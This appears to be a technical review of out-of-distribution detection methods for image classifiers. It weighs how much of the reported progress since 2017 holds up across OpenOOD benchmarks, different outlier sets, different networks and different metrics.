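*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* uses five seeds per setting. It first applies the Friedman test to check whether the methods' average ranks differ more than expected by chance. If they do, it compares every pair of methods and reports groups that do not differ significantly from one another, instead of single winners.

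The 22 scores form 231 pairs, and at the 5% level about 12 pairs would appear different by chance even if all the scores were equally good. The main analysis does not correct for this. A corrected version kept every score in the leading groups and sometimes added more, so the reported ties are more reliable than the reported exclusions. The leading groups were also larger with FPR@95, averaging 4.1 scores compared with 2.5 for the main metric, so FPR@95 separated the methods less clearly even though it is the more common metric.

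## How much progress since 2017 is real?

OpenOOD runs MSP, the 2017 baseline, on the same networks and outlier sets as its successors, so its results show how much later methods added. Two recent papers, one by Park and colleagues and the other Guglielmo and Masana's *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), extend these results to 2026. Both report one AUROC per benchmark, averaged over all its near-OOD and far-OOD sets. Their figures for the energy score are identical, so they almost certainly used the same protocol. The overall averages for SCALE and RAS are calculated from the published figures.

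| Method | Year | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 2017 | 89.83% | 78.60% | 87.41% | 81.55% | 84.35% |
| TempScale | 2017 | 90.01% | 79.46% | 87.97% | 83.39% | 85.21% |
| ODIN | 2018 | 86.26% | 79.49% | 87.13% | 83.58% | 84.12% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 2018 | 87.88% | 65.82% | 69.60% | 66.72% | 72.51% |
| Energy score | 2020 | 90.00% | 80.15% | 87.51% | 84.03% | 85.42% |
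| ReAct | 2021 | 89.31% | 80.52% | 88.13% | 87.15% | 86.28% |
| Nearest neighbours | 2022 | 92.19% | 81.66% | 88.52% | 82.55% | 86.23% |
| ASH | 2023 | 77.42% | 79.79% | 89.29% | 88.71% | 83.80% |
| SCALE | 2024 | 85.18% | 81.29% | 90.29% | 90.42% | 86.80% |
| RAS | 2026 | 90.24% | 82.09% | 89.51% | 86.55% | 87.10% |
| FOLD-R | 2026 | 92.30% | 82.22% | 89.07% | 88.04% | 87.91% |

RAS (ranked activation shift) is Guglielmo and Masana's method, and FOLD-R is Park and colleagues' curvature score combined with ReAct's cap.

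The average AUROC rose by 3.6 points in nine years, which means the share of ID and OOD pairs that the detector puts in the wrong order fell by a little under a quarter, from 15.7% to 12.1%. TempScale, which only divides the logits by a constant, had already achieved about a quarter of that gain in 2017. Progress was also uneven, with five of the ten later methods doing worse than the MSP on CIFAR-10. ASH has a lower overall average than the MSP despite leading it by seven points on ImageNet-1K.

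### Scores, training and outlier images

Zhang and colleagues used the same protocol to test post-hoc scores, training methods and training with outlier images. The table shows each group's largest near-OOD gain over the MSP, in AUROC points.

| ID data | MSP | Post-hoc score | Training without outlier images | Training with outlier images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.03% | +2.61 (nearest neighbours) | +4.65 (RotPred) | +6.79 (Outlier Exposure) |
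| CIFAR-100 | 80.27% | +0.78 (maximum logit) | +0.66 (VOS) | +8.03 (Outlier Exposure) |
| ImageNet-200 | 83.34% | +0.35 (TempScale) | none | +1.50 (Outlier Exposure) |
| ImageNet-1K | 76.02% | +2.15 (ASH) | +0.50 (RotPred) | not tested |

Each entry is the best result from several methods, selected after the results were known, so a user who had to choose a method in advance should expect worse performance. The best post-hoc scoring method is different in every row. VOS trains the network on artificial outliers it generates in feature space.

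Training on outlier images gives the largest gains, but only with one method, Outlier Exposure. Of the three other methods trained on the same images, two did worse than the MSP on CIFAR-100 near-OOD and the third gained 0.7 points. Much of Outlier Exposure's lead there probably comes from the resemblance between its training outliers and one of the test sets. On the far-OOD sets for ImageNet-200, it scored 89.0%, below the MSP's 90.1%.

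Some gains also come with lower classification accuracy or slower detection. Most training methods lowered classification accuracy by less than one point, but CSI lowered it from 77% to 62% on CIFAR-100. Nearest neighbours, ASH and RotPred can take far longer per image than the MSP, which needs almost no extra computation.

Zhang and colleagues' highest near-OOD result on ImageNet-1K, 82.16%, combines ASH with AugMix training. Comparing all four combinations shows where the gain comes from:

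| ImageNet-1K, ResNet-50 | Standard training | AugMix training |
|---|---|---|
| MSP, near-OOD | 76.02% | 77.49% |
| ASH, near-OOD | 78.17% | 82.16% |
| MSP, far-OOD | 85.23% | 86.67% |
| ASH, far-OOD | 95.74% | 96.05% |

On near-OOD, AugMix alone adds 1.47 points and ASH alone adds 2.15, but together they add 6.14, which is 2.52 more than the sum of their separate gains. On far-OOD, ASH alone accounts for almost all of the gain. It cuts the share of wrongly ordered pairs from 14.8% to 4.3% on far-OOD, but only from 24.0% to 21.8% on near-OOD. Zhang and colleagues suggest that near-OOD progress has been slower partly because researchers designed their methods on far-OOD sets.

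The far-OOD gain from ASH and AugMix repeats on ImageNet-200, where they reach 94.7% against 90.1% for the MSP with standard training. The near-OOD gain does not repeat, as the combination scores 82.9%, below the plain MSP's 83.3%, although the outlier sets are the same as for ImageNet-1K. None of the five other augmentations tested with ASH reached 80% on ImageNet-1K near-OOD, and each figure comes from a single network. The 82.16% from ASH and AugMix is therefore weak evidence of a general advance in detecting classes similar to the training classes.

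### Why did the original papers report larger gains?

Hassan and colleagues use the older collections of outlier sets from the papers that introduced ReAct, ASH and similar scores. Like OpenOOD, they use a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet-1K, so their results help show how much the choice of protocol matters. The table gives each score's gain or loss relative to the MSP, in AUROC points.

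| Test | ODIN | Energy score | ReAct | ASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, older sets | +3.9 | +2.9 | +3.9 | +4.7 |
| CIFAR-10, OpenOOD far-OOD | −2.8 | +0.5 | −0.3 | −12.2 |
| CIFAR-10, OpenOOD near-OOD | −5.2 | −0.5 | −0.9 | −12.8 |
| ImageNet-1K, older sets | +2.6 | +4.2 | +10.5 | +12.3 |
| ImageNet-1K, OpenOOD far-OOD | +4.2 | +4.2 | +8.4 | +10.5 |
| ImageNet-1K, OpenOOD near-OOD | −1.3 | −0.1 | +1.4 | +2.2 |

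The ImageNet gains persist on OpenOOD's far-OOD sets but mostly disappear on its near-OOD sets. The CIFAR-10 gains disappear even on the far-OOD sets. A stronger baseline can't explain the CIFAR-10 result, because the MSP baseline scored about the same in both studies (91.3% on the older sets and 90.7% on OpenOOD's far-OOD sets).

The outlier sets are one likely cause. Four of the six sets that Hassan and colleagues use with CIFAR show scenes, and one of these is the resized version of LSUN, whose widely used files contain artificial noise. Only one of OpenOOD's four far-OOD sets shows scenes. Training recipes and score settings may also differ, and the published averages do not separate these causes.

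For ASH, the variant matters too. Guglielmo and Masana tested three variants on CIFAR-10. The one that only removes small activations had the highest AUROC, 89.5%, which was still slightly below the MSP's. The one that also rescales the remaining activations had 82.9%, and the one that sets them to a common value had 77.5%, which is close to OpenOOD's figure for ASH.

ODIN and the Mahalanobis distance, both presented in 2018 as clear advances, score below the MSP on near-OOD detection in all four OpenOOD benchmarks. The Mahalanobis distance trails by four points on CIFAR-10 and by more than 20 on the other three. The large gain that Lee and colleagues reported for it on SVHN came from a version that used several layers and, according to Zhang and colleagues, settings tuned on test samples.

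The ImageNet-1K results for individual outlier sets, reprinted in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026), show how an advance can depend on the test:

| Method | iNaturalist | OpenImage-O | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.4% | 84.9% | 82.4% |
| ODIN | 91.2% | 88.2% | 89.0% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 63.7% | 69.3% | 89.8% |
| Energy score | 90.6% | 89.1% | 88.7% |

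A paper with results only on Textures could still report a seven-point gain for the Mahalanobis distance. The energy score beats the MSP on all three sets, but its gain is also largest on Textures (6.3 points) and smallest on iNaturalist (2.2), the least contaminated of the three.

The error metric can also hide or create progress. Liu and colleagues reported that the energy score lowered FPR@95 on CIFAR-10 from 51% to 33%, but in OpenOOD the energy score raised it from 37% to 48%. These results do not directly contradict each other, because OpenOOD treats OOD images as the positive class, so its figure depends heavily on the few outliers with the highest scores.

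### What do the newest methods add?

FOLD's results show how much of a new method's gain can come from one simple component. Before computing the curvature, Park and colleagues divide the feature vector h by a power of its length:

h̃ = h / ‖h‖^α

With α = 0, nothing changes, and with α = 1, every feature vector has length one. Long feature vectors produce large logits and therefore high confidence, whichever way they point. Park and colleagues also applied this step to the MSP:

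| Score | CIFAR-10, α = 0 | CIFAR-10, α = 1 | ImageNet-200, α = 0 | ImageNet-200, α between 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 89.83% | 92.01% | 87.41% | 88.31% |
| FOLD | 89.72% | 92.46% | 87.81% | 88.65% |

On CIFAR-10, FOLD without normalisation is no better than the MSP. With normalisation, FOLD scores 2.6 points above the original baseline, but the same step raises the MSP by 2.2 points, almost to the level of nearest neighbours (92.19%). Curvature adds less than half a point on either dataset.

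The best α for FOLD also differs widely between datasets, from about 1 for CIFAR to 0.2 for ImageNet. Park and colleagues' automatic version of FOLD chooses α using only ID images. It averages 86.24% over the four benchmarks, compared with 87.20% for FOLD with hand-set values and 86.28% for ReAct. FOLD's lead over older methods therefore depends on choosing α well for each dataset. The automatic version is still useful in practice because it matches ReAct without using any outliers for tuning, while OpenOOD allows the older methods to be tuned on a set of validation outliers.

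Headline percentages need care when comparing papers because some are relative changes and others are differences in percentage points. Hassan and colleagues report that Catalyst cuts FPR@95 on CIFAR-10 by 32.87%, which is a relative reduction from the best earlier result of 19.65% to 13.19%, or 6.5 points. The 1.63% that Park and colleagues report for AUROC is a difference in points. Hassan and colleagues also found only marginal gains over SCALE when they used CIFAR-100 as a near-OOD set for CIFAR-10.

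OpenOOD's leaderboard has a separate table for each of its six benchmarks, so a method can lead one of them without doing well overall. For example, in Denipitiyage and colleagues' comparison using what they call TinyImageNet as the ID dataset, RankOOD had the best near-OOD result but ranked in the top three on only two of the three far-OOD sets. On ImageNet-1K, SCALE still has a higher average than the 2026 methods in the first table. Wang and Xiao (2026), in *Attraction—Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, also found SCALE the strongest of the methods they compared on that benchmark.

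Wang and Xiao's own experiment is a warning about developing a method on one dataset. They moved each image's feature vector towards the training images of its most similar class and kept the highest similarity reached along the way. This can never lower an image's score, but it can raise an OOD image's score by more than an ID image's. What happens to the ranking depends on the pairs that change order:

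change in AUROC = share of pairs corrected − share of pairs spoiled

With the number of steps chosen on part of the ImageNet-1K validation data, AUROC rose by 1.1 points on the rest. With the same settings, AUROC fell in all nine runs on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, by an average of 0.4 to 1.4 points.

They also built a much simpler detector, a weighted sum of the MSP and the cosine similarity to the nearest class average. On ImageNet-1K validation data, with outliers from OpenImage-O, it raised AUROC from 84.8% to 92.0%. Most of that gain came from the similarity to class averages, which alone reached 91.2%. So a large improvement on far-OOD images doesn't require an elaborate method.

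### A better score or a stronger network?

A result from 2026 often differs from the 2017 baseline in both the detection score and the network. The effects of these two changes can be compared on ImageNet-1K using Park and colleagues' results, averaged over OpenOOD's five outlier sets. RegNet is a newer family of convolutional networks.

| Score | ResNet-50 | RegNet |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 81.55% | 88.05% |
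| Energy score | 84.03% | 92.82% |
| ReAct | 87.15% | 84.93% |
| ASH | 88.71% | 78.22% |
| FOLD | 85.74% | 93.78% |

Switching from the ResNet-50 to the RegNet adds 6.5 points with the MSP. Replacing the MSP with ASH on the ResNet-50 adds 7.2, so the MSP, the oldest score, is almost as good on the RegNet as ASH is on the ResNet-50. Using ASH on the RegNet would lose the gains from both changes, but FOLD on the RegNet is 12.2 points better than the MSP on the ResNet-50.

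NINCO's hand-checked images offer a cleaner test. In Bitterwolf and colleagues' comparison of ViTs of the same size, pretraining on ImageNet-21K alone lowers the MSP's FPR@95 by 17.6 points, and switching to the Mahalanobis distance alone lowers it by 9.5. Together they lower it by 42.0 points, from 69.5% to 27.5%. More than a third of that drop appears only when the two are combined, probably because the MSP uses only the classifier's output and so misses much of what pretraining adds to the features. The gain also depends on the pretraining recipe, since the same combination lowers FPR@95 by only 15.6 points for another ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21K.

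On the images in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, changing the network reduces error more than changing the score. Replacing a ResNet-50 with EVA02-L lowers the MSP's error rate from 85.8% to 70.5%. Keeping the ResNet-50 and choosing the best of 21 scores lowers the error rate only to 80.2%, and making both changes lowers it to 65.0%. EVA02-L differs from the ResNet-50 in size, design and pretraining, so this comparison does not show which of these helped. Size alone is not enough, because the much larger DINOv3-7B had an MSP error rate of 80.2%.

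Guglielmo and Masana show the opposite problem, a score whose gain disappears on newer networks. SCALE multiplies the feature vector by a factor that assumes no activation is negative, but eight of the ten high-accuracy ImageNet models they list have negative activations. RAS avoids this assumption by keeping only the order of the activations and replacing each one with the average activation of the same rank in ID images. If the average sorted vector is (0, 1, 2, 4), the features (0.1, 5, 0.2, 9) become (0, 2, 1, 4). The network then computes its logits from the new features.

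| Network (ImageNet-1K) | Energy score | ReAct | SCALE | RAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.0% | 87.2% | 90.4% | 86.6% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 76.8% | 84.3% | 59.1% | 83.8% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 59.4% | 80.9% | 65.2% | 84.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | 72.4% | 79.1% | 68.6% | 81.5% |

RAS scores almost four points lower on the ResNet-50, but its results are much more stable elsewhere. However, the main comparison leaves out the MSP, which beats the energy score on many modern networks. RAS's 25-point gain over the energy score on ConvNeXt-B may therefore be mostly due to the energy score's poor performance on that network.

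### Two readings of the record

A sceptic can argue that researchers have mainly fitted their scores to one network and a few outlier sets. ASH and SCALE perform best on the public ResNet-50, but they fail on several newer networks and do worse than the MSP on CIFAR-10. SCALE's theoretical justification assumes that activations are higher relative to their spread on ID images than on OOD images, but Guglielmo and Masana found this to be false in three of OpenOOD's four standard set-ups. On ImageNet-OOD, which introduces new classes with little change in style, none of the newer scores that Yang and colleagues tested beat the MSP by even one point.

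The evidence for real progress is that gains recur in separate experiments. On Hassan and colleagues' ImageNet sets, SCALE beat the MSP by 10.8 to 13.0 points on four convolutional networks (ResNet-34, ResNet-50, MobileNet-v2 and DenseNet-121). Contamination in Places and Textures makes the size of that gain uncertain, but ASH also beat the MSP by an average of 5.5 points across 13 networks on the much cleaner OpenImage-O. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K lowered the average error rate on both NINCO and Fi-ImageNet-1k. In the main Fi-ImageNet-1k comparison, the relative Mahalanobis distance with scaled features had a lower error rate than the MSP on all eight supervised networks, by an average of 8.1 points.

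These readings conflict less than they seem to, because most of the sceptic's evidence concerns near-OOD images and changes of network, while the largest repeated gains are on far-OOD images and older convolutional networks. Someone who runs an ordinary ResNet and mainly expects far-OOD inputs can detect many more of them than was possible with the MSP in 2017. But the sceptic is right that an ImageNet-1K result on a ResNet-50 is weak evidence of how a method will perform on another network.

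The remaining disagreement is partly about how much credit OOD detection research deserves for the progress. The networks with the best features came mostly from general image recognition research and were not designed to detect unknown classes. Users benefit regardless, but the fair way to judge research on detection scores is to compare the scores with the MSP on the same new network, where the near-OOD gains are smaller and less consistent.

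### A saturated benchmark is not a solved problem

A benchmark is saturated when its scores no longer distinguish between good detectors. OpenOOD's far-OOD average for ImageNet-1K is nearly saturated. ASH reached 95.7%, and 96.1% with AugMix. The estimated limit is about 95.4% for a detector that treats ID objects in the outlier sets like any other ID objects. Some further gains could therefore come from wrongly rejecting known classes.

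OOD detection is solved only if detectors make few enough mistakes in use, and an AUROC of 96% doesn't guarantee that. Catalyst with ReAct has an average AUROC of 96.2% on its four ImageNet OOD sets, but at the usual threshold, which wrongly flags 5% of ID images, it still accepts 17% of OOD images. Suppose a system receives 10,000 images, of which 100 are OOD. At those rates, the detector flags 83 of the 100 OOD images and 495 of the 9,900 ID images, so 86% of its alarms are false.

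Detectors perform much worse on harder images. EVA02-L with its best detection score wrongly accepts 17% of NINCO images as in-distribution, but 65% of Fi-ImageNet-1k images, which is 1.3 times its rate on the hardest older set. The 65% rate does not apply to ordinary new objects, but it shows that current detectors cannot recognise every unfamiliar class.

A low score can leave little room for improvement. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the best near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-1K is almost 18 points below 100%, but only about seven points below the estimated limit of 89.6%. The limit is below 100% because many images in SSB-hard show known classes.
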